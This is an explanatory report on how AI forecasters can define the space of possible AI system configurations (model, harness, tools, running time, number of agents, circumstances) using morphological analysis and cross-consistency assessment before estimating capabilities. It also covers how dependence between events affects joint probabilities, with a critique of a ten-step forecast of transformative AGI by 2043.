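# How forecasters define which AI systems are possible before forecasting what they can do

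## What a configuration is and why it comes before the forecast

AI forecasters try to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by what date. They survey researchers, run prediction markets, extrapolate test scores and model the growth of computing power. Any date or probability they produce refers to some kind of system, but they often don't describe that system.

Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether AI could take over the maintenance of a large company's software by 2030. The one who says no pictures a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, answering a single question in under a minute. The one who says yes pictures a thousand copies of that model working for a week on a shared project, with a web browser, a place to run code and files for their notes. They may agree completely about the model, and more evidence about it would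 not settle their disagreement, because they are assuming different numbers of copies, working times and surrounding software. The surrounding software matters because, as *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a model call on its own cannot keep resources from one call to the next, act on outside systems or sustain work over time.

### The basic terms

A *component* is any part of an AI system or its circumstances that can vary, such as the computation used to train it, the tools it may use, or the company that owns it. An *option* is one of the forms a component can take. A *configuration* consists of exactly one option for every component, and the *configuration space* is the set of all configurations that can be made from a given list of components and options. Writing such a list and working through the combinations is the core of a method called morphological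 analysis.

Consider an invented list with three options for tools (none, web search or code execution), three for running time (a minute, an hour or a week) and three for the number of copies (one, ten or a thousand). These options give a space of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations. One forecaster has in mind (none, a minute, one copy) and the other something close to (code execution, a week, a thousand copies), at the opposite corner of the space. The list has no entry for memory, so all 27 configurations share some unstated arrangement for it.

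Some of the 27 may be out of reach at a particular date, perhaps because a thousand copies running for a week would need more chips than anyone owns. Removing the impossible ones leaves the *feasible set*. It always carries a date, since new hardware can bring a configuration back. If $F_t$ is the feasible set at date $t$ and $s(x,\tau)$ is the score of configuration $x$ on task $\tau$, then the *capability ceiling* on that task is

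$$C_t(\tau) = \max_{x \in F_t} s(x,\tau).$$

Because the ceiling is a maximum over the listed configurations, leaving out one that somebody could build can lower the estimate but never raise it, while including an impossible one can raise it but never lower it.

### Four levels at which to divide a system

Forecasters can cut an AI system into components at four levels.

| Level | Components | Examples of options |
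|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | compute (the amount of computation), data, algorithms | ten times today's largest training run; mostly synthetic text |
| Trained model | the finished model itself | a small model; a large one that also reads images |
| System around the model | harness, tools, memory, running time, number of agents, human oversight | one agent for an hour; fifty agents for a week with a person approving each purchase |
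| Circumstances | owner, access, rules | internal use only; sale to the public; a licence requirement |

Training inputs appeal to forecasters because they are quantities. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) works through the case of a company that wants to predict the accuracy of language models it hasn't yet trained from their training compute, amount of text and number of adjustable parameters. This is much harder from outside the company. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for 62 selected systems up to August 2026. Of the 27 closed systems, those whose developers keep the model itself private, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a "time horizon" from the evaluation organisation METR, meaning the length of task, measured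 in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Costa's sample doesn't cover every system, but seven is very few for estimating how capability depends on inputs. Lack of data also limits how finely forecasters can divide progress into components. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses just two, base capabilities and reasoning capabilities, and acknowledges that separating out data engineering, training algorithms and network architecture would require more public information.

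The trained model needs its own level because the inputs to training do not determine how able the model will be. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point about proposals to define advanced AI by a threshold of training compute. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get models of different ability, and a developer who knows the threshold can train just below it.

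Around the model sits the *harness*, the software that gives it instructions, tools, memory and repeated turns. (Some writers call it a scaffold.) *Raven* (2026) offers a compact definition: an agent is a function of a model and a harness,

$$a_i = \operatorname{Agent}(M_i, h_i).$$

Several agents may share one model, and one agent may supply several workers, so a configuration specifies the number of AIs separately from which AI is used. The choice of harness can also matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

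Costa turns this into bookkeeping. An observed score $Y$ depends on the model $m$, the benchmark $b$ and its version $v$, the prompting or agent protocol $p$, the budget of computation at the time of use $r$, the judge or scoring procedure $j$, and the date $t$:

$$Y = f_{b,v}\big(\theta(m,t),\, p,\, r,\, j\big) + \text{error}.$$

In this slightly simplified notation, $\theta$ is the underlying ability, which nobody observes directly, and $f$ is the function that turns it into a score. The equation serves as a checklist, and Costa does not fit it to data. It also explains how a trend line can rise when the model has not changed, because somebody changed $p$ or $r$. In this report's terms, $p$ and $r$ belong to the system around the model, while $b$, $v$ and $j$ describe the measuring instrument and are not part of any configuration.

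Running time is part of a configuration, though people tend to treat it as a detail of testing. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability as the set of targets that a system can reach within stated budgets of work. A system that needs a month to derive an answer doesn't have that capability at a budget of one hour. Under this definition, the question "can AI do this?" is incomplete unless it specifies a budget.

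Circumstances are the easiest level to forget because they can change while the software stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers and outside developers due to get it over the following days. Until then, AI could do different things for those organisations than for everyone else, though the model was the same. Access hardly matters if a forecaster is asking whether such a system exists, but it may determine the answer if the question is what small firms will be doing with AI.

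### Scoping and forecasting

*Scoping* means working out which systems could exist by a given date, and *forecasting* means estimating what those systems could do, and when. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a formal framework for forecasting. In its simplest form, the forecaster estimates $\hat{p}(V \mid \langle i, s, u\rangle)$, the distribution of some measure of success $V$ given a task instance $i$, a system $s$ and a user $u$. The system may be one that does not exist yet, a property the paper calls "hypotheticality". But because the estimate is conditional on $s$, somebody has to describe $s$ before the predictor can return a number.

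For a task that someone attempts with a single system, the two steps combine as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{x \in F_t} P(x)\, P(\text{success} \mid x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that the person uses configuration $x$. The two forecasters from the beginning could agree on every term $P(\text{success} \mid x)$ and still give very different answers, because one puts nearly all the weight on a lone model and the other on a large team of agents. If so, they should stop arguing about intelligence and talk about budgets and software.

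Scoping can't all be done in advance, though. If AI systems speed up AI research, an assumption in several of the models that Sarma and colleagues review, then what systems can do in 2028 affects which systems are possible in 2030. A forecaster would then have to list the systems possible over the next year or two, forecast what they can do, and use that forecast to draw up the next list.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research agenda for AI forecasting, based on asking experts which questions and methods should come first. The study used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the pooled answers and then rate them. Of 32 people invited, 15 answered and 12 went on to give ratings from 1 to 5. They rated the question of how to "decompose abstract AI technologies into more easily forecastable targets" above average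 for both importance (4.11, against 3.83 across all the questions) and feasibility (3.64, against 3.35).

That decomposes the *target* rather than the system. It replaces a vague goal with something a forecaster can check, such as a score on a named test by a named date. The experiment that Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose comes a little closer to decomposing the system. Forecasters would predict the best score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from the size of the largest trained model and the size of the largest cleaned dataset. This leaves out harnesses and running time, which is reasonable for a test that a model takes without tools. The question on their list closest to scoping asked how to identify the most plausible paths for various transformative AI systems. It averaged 4.20 for importance but only 2.83 for feasibility. Only nine people rated it, so the second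 decimal place is meaningless, but these experts seem to have thought scoping was well worth doing and doubted that anyone could do it.

Six years later, a review of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters still define the target mostly by tasks or effects. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human authors checked and revised it.) The review describes AGI as "a family of related concepts" with no single threshold. One common definition requires systems that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, and another requires changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Hardly any of the definitions listed describe the system that does the work. One exception requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks "given adequate resources", but it doesn't specify how much is adequate.

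The review separates three events a forecaster might try to date: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it; its deployment in widely used products; and the start of measurable effects on society. Most current methods aim at the first. They estimate when at least one feasible configuration will reach the required level, whatever it costs and whoever owns it. A forecast of deployment concerns the much smaller set of configurations with particular owners, prices and permissions. Confusing the two can lead to large errors. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Framing effects probably account for part of that 69-year gap, but full automation also requires economic deployment.

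### What "independent" can mean

People use "independent" for at least three different assumptions about the parts of a system. A forecaster who divides a system into parts and treats them as independent can be right about one of these assumptions and wrong about the others.

*Free combination* is the assumption that it is possible to combine any option for one component with any option for another. Suppose one component is how the developer releases a model, and another is the developer's power to withdraw it. The options "anyone may download it" and "can shut off every copy" are each possible alone, but they can't be combined because the developer can't shut off copies on other people's machines.

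*Independent probabilities* is the assumption that learning how one component turned out does not change the odds for another, so that $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)$. Two options can be compatible without being independent. For example, if a company has built an enormous data centre, it is more likely both to train a larger model and to run thousands of agents at once, because the same chips can serve both purposes.

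*Additive effects* is the assumption that a component contributes the same gain whatever the other components are. This one is about performance, and an invented example shows how it fails. A base system scores 20 on some test. Change A alone, say a better model, brings the score to 30. Change B alone, a better harness, brings it to 25. If effects add, the two together should give 20 + 10 + 5 = 35. The actual score with both is 50. The *interaction* is the difference between what the changes do together and the sum of what they do separately:

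$$50 - 30 - 25 + 20 = 15.$$

With an interaction this large, the better model's contribution has no single value. It added 10 points with the old harness and 25 with the new one. *From Grind to Grasp* sets a rule for showing that a component puts a target within reach, which is that the system must meet the budget with the component and exceed it with a specific alternative. The rest of the system has to be fixed and recorded, or a forecaster can learn little from the comparison about any other configuration.

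Interactions can also be negative. *SemaClaw* (2026) asks whether harness engineering is a substitute for model capability or a complement to it. If a good harness mainly makes up for a weak model's mistakes, a better model leaves it less to fix, and the combined score might be 32 where addition predicts 35, an interaction of −3. If the harness enables work that only a strong model can do, the combined score is closer to the 50. A forecaster who tests each change separately cannot tell which case applies, because the separate scores, 30 and 25, are the same in both.

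The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale. A multiplies the score by 1.5 and B by 1.25, so a forecaster who multiplies these ratios would predict 37.5 for the pair, while one who adds the point gains would predict 35. A result of 50 exceeds both predictions, but a result of 36 would be a positive interaction in points and a negative one in ratios. Small interactions therefore mean little until the forecaster defines "no interaction".

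In the extreme case, two changes do nothing separately but have an effect together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses the term "joint emergence" for two capabilities that together produce a third that neither produces alone, and notes that a diagram with arrows running from single capabilities to their consequences cannot represent this. Testing one change at a time can't detect it either. If the base system scores 0, and still scores 0 with only A or only B added, a forecaster who assumes additive effects will predict 0 for the pair, even if the pair would score higher.

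## Splitting a system into parts and combining the options

Morphological analysis began in astronomy. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed it in the 1940s to make researchers consider every possible solution to a problem, including those they would normally dismiss. His *Morphological astronomy* describes "total research" in which "no stone is left unturned". Zwicky (1948) presented the method at Oxford in his *Halley lecture*. Lecturers in the series usually discussed a celestial phenomenon, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Zwicky, Fritz*, much of the audience must have found his talk rather impenetrable.

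### Zwicky's box

*Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes how Zwicky demonstrated the method by designing a new type of telescope. He listed the attributes a telescope can have and the forms each can take. For example, the recording device might be a photographic plate, an ionisation chamber or a photocell, and the optics might reflect, refract or diffract the light. Picking one entry from every list gives a type of telescope, and multiplying the lengths of the lists gives the number of types. The analyst then assesses each type, rejecting combinations that can't work while staying open to strange ones that nobody has considered. It is hard to do both because a strange combination can look impossible at first.

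In 1962 Zwicky did the same for engines. Six components with 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 options gave him 576 conceivable propulsion systems. Ken Norris, whose firm used the approach to develop the record-breaking Bluebird cars and hydroplane, proposed in 1963 that engineers look into using computers to eliminate combinations, so that the process would depend less on intuition. In 1991 three researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center used a table of computer input devices to show why a mouse works better than a "head-mouse", and where to look for something better than a mouse. An AI forecaster wants such a table for much the same purpose, to find systems that nobody has built yet.

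Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, breaks Zwicky's procedure into five steps. The analyst states the problem as exactly as possible, divides it into components with options, builds a table of all combinations (the "morphological box"), removes the inconsistent ones, and selects the best of the rest for practical use. Each component's options should cover every possibility without overlapping. A forecaster can follow the first four steps but must then estimate what the remaining systems could do, and the method doesn't help with that. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, calls the modern version a "non-quantified" method that works with categories, and Johansen states that an analyst can use it only to determine whether a configuration is consistent. In the notation of the previous section, the method yields the feasible set $F_t$ but not the scores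 $s(x,\tau)$.

This literature uses other terms for the same things. In the Swedish Morphological Society's *List of Terms pertaining to Morphological Analysis*, components are called parameters, options are called conditions or values, and the configuration space is called the problem space. The "solution space" is close to the feasible set, but it isn't necessarily tied to a date.

### Counting configurations and pairs

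Suppose a list has $n$ components and component $i$ has $k_i$ options. The number of configurations is the product of the option counts,

$$N = k_1 \times k_2 \times \cdots \times k_n .$$

This number grows so fast that analysts rarely examine every configuration. They judge pairs of options instead. If two options can't occur together, every configuration containing both is impossible, so one judgement may remove thousands of configurations. To count the pairs, multiply the option counts of two components, do this for every two components, and add up the results:

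$$D = \sum_{i<j} k_i k_j .$$

Tom Ritchey, a former research director at Sweden's defence research agency, has used this shortcut, called *cross-consistency assessment*, in more than 100 computer-aided projects since 1995. Ritchey (2015) explains in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* why it saves work. With four options per component, five components give 1,024 configurations but only 160 pairs of options, and nine components give 262,144 configurations but only 576 pairs. At a minute per judgement, an analyst could check the 576 pairs in under ten hours, while checking the configurations would take about six months of nonstop work.

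Two models with the same number of configurations can require different numbers of judgements about pairs of options. Ritchey's model of how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for chemical accidents has five components with 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 options. A model of threats to Norway that Johansen describes has four components with 4, 4, 8 and 6 options. Both have 768 configurations, but the Swedish model requires 144 judgements and the Norwegian one 176.

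### Reasons for crossing out a pair

In Ritchey's method, the analyst first asks whether two components constrain each other *directly*. If they don't, the analyst leaves every pair of their options blank. If they do, the analyst asks whether each pair can coexist. Ritchey generally uses three marks: a hyphen for a good fit, K for possible but unlikely or not ideal, and X for impossible. Zwicky, working by hand, had only "possible" and "not possible".

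An X can mark three kinds of exclusion. *Logical* exclusions follow from the meanings of the words. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. *Empirical* exclusions rest on what people know about the world, including the current state of technology. A disaster-planning study in Kobe ruled out preventing earthquakes, though Ritchey adds "yet". *Normative* exclusions concern what people ought to do. Fire chiefs working on the chemical-accident model pointed out that handing out expensive specialist equipment without training anyone to use it was possible but bad policy. Other normative exclusions are ethical, such as refusing to use an assessment of pupils' moral values for certain purposes.

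Forecasters estimating what AI systems could do should exclude a configuration only for logical or empirical reasons, because somebody may well build a system even if it is unethical. Crossing out "thousands of agents with no human supervision" on ethical grounds would lower the estimated ceiling without making the system any harder to build. A legal ban might change what developers do, but the forecaster then has to judge empirically how it would be enforced. Ritchey warns against mixing values with evidence, and recording the type of reason beside each X makes the normative ones easy to remove later.

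### A worked example

Here is a small configuration space for AI systems, laid out as a morphological box.

| Model | Running time | Memory | Tools | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | seconds | context window only | none | one |
| frontier | hours | external store | sandbox | many |
| | days | | live internet | |

A laptop model is small enough to run on a laptop, and a frontier model is among the most capable available. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. An external store holds notes that the model can save and consult later. A sandbox is an isolated place to run code.

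The box has 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 configurations. The ten pairs of components contribute

$$6+4+6+4+6+9+6+6+4+6 = 57$$

pairs of options. (In a space this small, judging pairs saves hardly any work.) Suppose the forecaster excludes three of them, all on empirical grounds. These exclusions are assumptions for illustration and not findings about real systems.

- A laptop model with many agents, because the machine can't run enough copies.
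- Days of running time with only a context window, because the window fills up.
- Days of running time with no tools, because the system runs out of useful things to do.

Three of the four combinations of model and number of agents remain. Running times of seconds and hours each allow all 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of memory and tools. A running time of days allows only two, an external store with either a sandbox or live internet. That makes 3 × (6 + 6 + 2) = 42 configurations.

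Now suppose there is also a budget. It covers a frontier model running for days, many copies of a frontier model running for a shorter time, or many agents running for days on a cheap model. It does not cover many copies of a frontier model running for days. This rules out two of the 42 configurations, one with a sandbox and one with live internet, leaving 40. Checking each of the 57 pairs against the budget would not reveal this problem, because every pair is affordable.

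Laptop models with many agents are already ruled out, so any remaining system that runs many agents for days must use a frontier model. Crossing out "days with many agents" would therefore also leave 40 systems, but it would be a mistake, because that pair is affordable in itself. If a better laptop later made many small agents possible, that X would still wrongly exclude cheap systems that could run for days.

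A safer fix is to merge two components. If running time and agents become a single component with six options, such as "days, many agents", the budget limit becomes an ordinary conflict between that option and "frontier". The box still has 72 configurations, and the number of pairs of options rises only from 57 to 58. The forecaster could also read through the 42 surviving configurations and work out the cost of each. Zwicky's telescope exercise similarly assessed whole combinations. In a space of 262,144 configurations, a computer would have to apply the budget rule to each survivor, so somebody must first think of the rule. Actual limits on money, chips and electricity often involve more than two components, because several parts of a system draw on the same supply.

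The opposite mistake is to exclude too much. In this example, memory and tools both constrain running time, but they don't constrain each other. An analyst thinking of long projects might decide that live internet access is useless with only a context window, and cross out that pair too. This would remove six more configurations, all systems that look something up and finish within hours. Ritchey warns against this error, which he calls over-constraining, where the analyst adds a spurious direct link between two components that are linked only through a third. He says beginners tend to look for incompatibilities in every block.

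### How much one judgement can matter

The pairwise step in the example leaves 42 configurations. It would leave 56 without the laptop exclusion, 48 without the memory exclusion, or 45 without the tools exclusion. The tools exclusion is the easiest to dispute, since a system could plausibly spend days on a mathematical proof using only its own notes. The three extra configurations might include the best one for that kind of task, so the number of configurations that depend on a judgement is a poor guide to how much that judgement matters for the forecast.

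In Johansen's Norwegian study, ruling out one possibility helped remove an entire goal from the analysis. A small group of experts prepared the study for a national defence review in 2007. They split each scenario into four components: the actor, its goal, its method and its means. Of the 768 configurations, 12 survived, and the group sorted these into six classes of scenario, from "strategic attack" to crime. They ruled out a state taking military control of all of Norway because they considered Russia the only candidate and judged that it lacked the capacity to do this then or in the foreseeable future. They also assumed that a foreign power could change Norway's regime only by controlling the whole territory, so they excluded regime change as a goal altogether.

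Both are open to challenge. An attacker might try to install a new government by seizing only the capital, and Russia's capacity could change. Johansen acknowledges that changing the assessment of any pair would alter the result, and recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst tries alternative judgements and sees how the result changes. Skipping this seems unwise when an exclusion removes an entire option.

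Ritchey finds that most models keep between 1% and 10% of their configurations. The Norwegian study kept 1.6%, while the AI example kept 40 out of 72, or 56%. According to Ritchey, models of the long-term future often keep a large share because few developments that far ahead can be confidently excluded, so a high share isn't a sign of sloppy work. Someone forecasting AI should therefore expect a longer list of remaining configurations for 2035 than for next year, and should be suspicious of a shorter one.

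### From the feasible set to the ceiling

Because the capability ceiling is a maximum, omitting a feasible configuration never raises it and admitting an infeasible one never lowers it. In symbols, with $G$ for the forecaster's set and $F$ for the true feasible set,

$$G \subseteq F \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{x \in G} s(x) \le \max_{x \in F} s(x), \qquad G \supseteq F \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{x \in G} s(x) \ge \max_{x \in F} s(x).$$

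Wrongly including or excluding a configuration changes the ceiling only if that configuration would score higher than the best of the others. If the two unaffordable systems in the example would score 80 on some test and the best affordable one 65, the pairwise check alone gives a ceiling of 80, and adding the budget limit lowers it to 65. If the unaffordable systems would score 60, the ceiling is 65 with or without the budget limit.

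If every X is correct, pairwise checking keeps all the feasible configurations on the list but may also keep some infeasible ones, so the estimated ceiling for that list is either right or too high. Over-constraining biases the estimate downward. If a forecaster makes both mistakes, the errors may cancel by luck.

The forecaster can express this uncertainty with Ritchey's middle mark, K, by calculating the ceiling twice, once using only the configurations with no K in any pair and once including the doubtful ones. If the marks are sound and no shared limit, such as the budget, has been overlooked, the true ceiling for the listed configurations lies between the two results. If the gap between them is narrow, the doubtful cases don't matter for this task, but if it is wide, the forecaster knows which pairs to investigate.

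All this assumes that the scores are known exactly. *Model Capacity Frontier* (Zhao, Li and Shirado, 2026) estimates a closely related quantity, the best performance that a simulation can reach across its admissible settings, from a limited number of noisy runs. The paper identifies two opposing errors. Testing too few settings makes the estimate too pessimistic, because an untested setting may be better. Noise makes it too optimistic, because some of the settings that look best were just lucky. The error from noise can be large. If all 40 configurations in the example had a true score of 50, and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best measured score would average about 56.5. Retesting the top-scoring configuration is a way to check for this with little extra work.

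Zhao and colleagues also set the allowed range of each setting in advance, using earlier research and measurements that are independent of the final scores. Otherwise a simulation could fit the data well with absurd settings. AI forecasters should likewise decide which configurations are feasible before they look at the scores, because it's easy to find reasons why a configuration is impossible after seeing that it gives an implausibly high forecast.

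Each ceiling also applies to only one task. Zhao and colleagues studied a simulation of about 12,000 people leaving a university ceremony. Adding a language model made the crowd's direction of movement more realistic but its timing and location less so, so they report a frontier of trade-offs instead of a single best setting. The highest scores for coding and conversation may likewise come from two different AI systems, so listing all the ceilings together does not describe a single system that anyone could build.

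### Weaknesses in the list itself

Choosing the components and options takes judgement, and Johansen says there are infinitely many ways to divide up a problem. He cites advice that components should be meaningful, about equally important, abstract, straightforward and independent of each other, while having many internal connections. The last two requirements are in tension, and the advice gives no limit on how much connection is acceptable.

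Ritchey tolerates more overlap between components. In the bomb-shelter study, one of the two contradictory components came from a technical feasibility study and the other from a government programme. He argues that the purpose of the exercise was to expose this conflict, which purists would have removed beforehand. Exposing conflicts makes sense when people disagree about policy. In a capability forecast, overlapping components mostly create extra work, but they do little harm if the analyst removes the contradictory combinations.

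Overlapping *options* within one component are a bigger problem, and they occur in the AI example. A system with live internet access may also have a sandbox, and it is unclear where in the box to put a system with internet access but nowhere to run code. Splitting "tools" into two yes-or-no components would fix this but would increase the count to 96 configurations and 70 pairs. The options are also not exhaustive, since many models fall between the laptop and the frontier.

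Ritchey handles problems of this kind by revising the list during the assessment. If an option is too broad to give a clear answer, the group splits it. If two neighbouring options get the same marks throughout, the group merges them. If an option under one component is incompatible with every option under another, the group adds "none of the above" or "not relevant" to the second component. For instance, a component for how agents divide their work would need "not relevant" for systems with one agent. The first attempt at an assessment usually shows that some concepts are too vague to use, which is why Ritchey calls the procedure a "garbage detector".

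In AI forecasting, options should stay separate if they differ in their likely scores, even when they have the same constraints. In the example, "seconds" and "hours" get identical marks in every pair, and so do "sandbox" and "live internet". Ritchey's rule would merge both and shrink the space from 72 configurations to 32. That would be harmless if the forecaster only needed to know which options can coexist. But a system may do far better with hours than with seconds, and merging them would hide the difference that the forecaster wants to measure.

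Judging the pairs will not reveal a missing component. The example has no component for human supervision. Adding one with two options, "a person approves each step" and "no approval", would double the space to 144 configurations and add 24 pairs. None of the original 57 judgements would have prompted the forecaster to add it. A "none of the above" option doesn't help, because it covers only missing options within components already on the list. Johansen says an analyst cannot be certain that no scenario lies beyond the limits of the box, and adds that every scientific result is open to challenge by new evidence. That is fair, but it means Zwicky's "no stone is left unturned" can apply only to the components on the list.

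The practitioners guard against missing components mainly by working in groups. Specialists from different fields are more likely to notice what one of them has left out, and they often find they have been using the same word for different things. Ritchey wants an outside facilitator with no stake in the result. He also keeps senior managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate, and sends them the questions that only they can decide. The group writes down the reason for each judgement as it goes, so that outsiders can later ask why a pair was judged impossible, or demand an example of a pair judged possible.

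These precautions are sensible, but it is harder to say whether they are enough. The Swedish Morphological Society raises the question of whether expert groups' judgement can rest on a sound scientific basis, and thinks it can. Ritchey's evidence for his rules is two decades of running workshops. A stronger test would be to give the same problem to several separate groups and compare their feasible sets, or to check whether old lists contained what people later built. A group can also share a blind spot. If all its members work with chatbots, they may forget systems that run unattended, and good facilitation won't necessarily remind them.

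### Feasible configurations with no route to them

A configuration can pass every check and still be out of reach if developers can't get to it from the systems they already have. *Exploring high-level Perspectives on Self-Configuration Capabilities of Systems* (Lodwich, 2016), an essay its author describes as opinionated and not peer reviewed, distinguishes between configuration as the state a system is in and configuration as the process of moving from one state to another. A system that reconfigures itself needs an efficient way to change states and has to avoid dangerous or irreversible ones along the way. Morphological analysis describes possible states but not how to move between them.

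In the AI example, suppose a developer starts with a laptop model that runs for seconds with a context window, no tools and one agent. The developer wants to run the same model for days with an external store and a sandbox, but can change only one component at a time. The developer could make the three changes in six orders. Only two of these avoid the configurations that the forecaster has excluded, because the longer running time has to come last.

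In this small space some order always works, but that isn't guaranteed in general. Suppose a company could afford a large team of agents only with the profits from a simpler product, but nobody wants that product and no investor will provide the money instead. The team would be physically possible and might pay for itself once it existed, but the company would have no way to fund it. A system can also be out of reach because there isn't enough time to build what it needs. For example, a system for 2028 may fit within that year's supply of chips and electricity but require a data centre whose construction should have begun in 2025.

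If $R_t$ is the set of configurations that someone can reach by date $t$, then $R_t$ is a subset of $F_t$, and the ceiling over $R_t$ is no higher than the ceiling over $F_t$. The difference probably matters most for short-term forecasts, when developers have little time to find a way around an obstacle. To estimate it, a forecaster could list, for each promising configuration, the shortest series of changes that leads to it from today's systems and how long each change would take. A table of pairs can't record this information, because a route connects whole configurations. The 40 survivors in the example allow 40 × 39 = 1,560 moves from one to another, but a developer needs to examine only the routes that start from what it already has.

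## What dependence between parts does to probabilities

Suppose a certain AI system will exist by 2035 only if ten things all go right, and a forecaster gives each of them a 60% chance. If the ten are independent, so that learning one outcome doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all ten go right is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6%. Often, though, one success makes the next more likely. If the first step has a 60% chance and each later step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the result is 0.6 × 0.9⁹, about 23%. If all ten depend on a single breakthrough, and so succeed or fail together, it is 60%.

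Three forecasters could hold these three views and still agree that each step, taken alone, has a 60% chance of success. The middle forecaster might think that each step depends only on the one before it, with a 90% chance if that step succeeds and a 15% chance if it fails, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. The ten separate probabilities are therefore consistent with overall probabilities that differ by a factor of 100.

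A system might have five alternative designs, each with a 20% chance of working, and need only one of them to work. If the designs are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they all succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on whether anyone can make a certain memory chip, the chance is only 20%.

Forecasting what AI can do requires estimating both the chance that all of several things happen and the chance that at least one does. A configuration exists only if all its components do, while the capability ceiling reaches a given level if any feasible configuration does. Under positive dependence, where one success makes the others more likely, multiplying as if the outcomes were independent understates the chance that all succeed and overstates the chance that at least one does. Negative dependence reverses both errors. If the five designs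 compete for a single grant, and whichever wins it is certain to work, the chance of at least one success is 100%.

Three or more outcomes can be positively dependent in every pair and still be less likely to all occur together than if they were independent. Suppose a budget can fund any two of three components but never all three. Each of the three pairs has a 20% chance of being funded, and there is a 40% chance that nothing is. Each component then has a 40% chance of being funded, so independence would give each pair a 16% chance, which is less than the actual 20%. Independence would give the full set a 6.4% chance, but the actual chance is zero.

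### How far the separate probabilities can go

If a forecaster knows only the separate probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the joint probabilities must lie within these limits, known as the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \le P(\text{all}) \le \min_i p_i,$$

$$\max_i p_i \le P(\text{any}) \le \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i p_i\Big).$$

For ten steps at 60% each, the chance that all succeed can be anywhere from zero to 60%, too wide a range to be much help. The range narrows when each step is nearly certain. Ten steps at 95% each have a 5% chance of failure, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 50%, which happens if no two failures occur together. The chance that all ten succeed is therefore between 50% and 95%, and about 60% if the steps are independent. For the five designs at 20% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 20% and 100%.

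To get a narrower answer, the forecaster has to say something about the dependence, and a good way to start is to name a shared cause. Suppose there is an even chance that investment in AI stays high. If it does, each of the ten steps has a 90% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 30% chance. Every step still has a 60% chance overall. But if the steps are independent once the level of investment is settled, the chance that all succeed is

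$$0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.3^{10} \approx 0.17.$$

That is about 29 times the answer from simple multiplication. Investment is also easier to debate than the correlations among ten events.

### A ten-step forecast for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a chain of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, their entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI, roughly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour, and listed ten events that would have to happen by 2043.

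| Required event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
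| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The result is this low mainly because the five technical and industrial events have a joint probability of only 1.1%. The chance of avoiding all five derailments is 38%.

One reader objected that people can multiply probabilities only if the events are independent. That is a mistake, because the chain rule

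$$P(A_1 \text{ and} \dots \text{and } A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

always holds, however strongly the events depend on each other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier events had happened. They agreed with the reader that AI progress, running costs and the scale of manufacturing are "massively correlated", and said that without this assumption their figure for chip and power production would be much lower than 46%. Conditioning also raised some of the risks. They thought a world on its way to transformative AGI would be more exposed to war, regulation and engineered pandemics.

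So they didn't make the simplest error, and they acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. The ten probabilities need a geometric mean of about 79% to reach an overall probability of 10%, and 93% to reach 50%. Whether it is reasonable to require such high probabilities depends on whether the conditional figures are right and whether all ten events are necessary.

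### The multiple-stage fallacy

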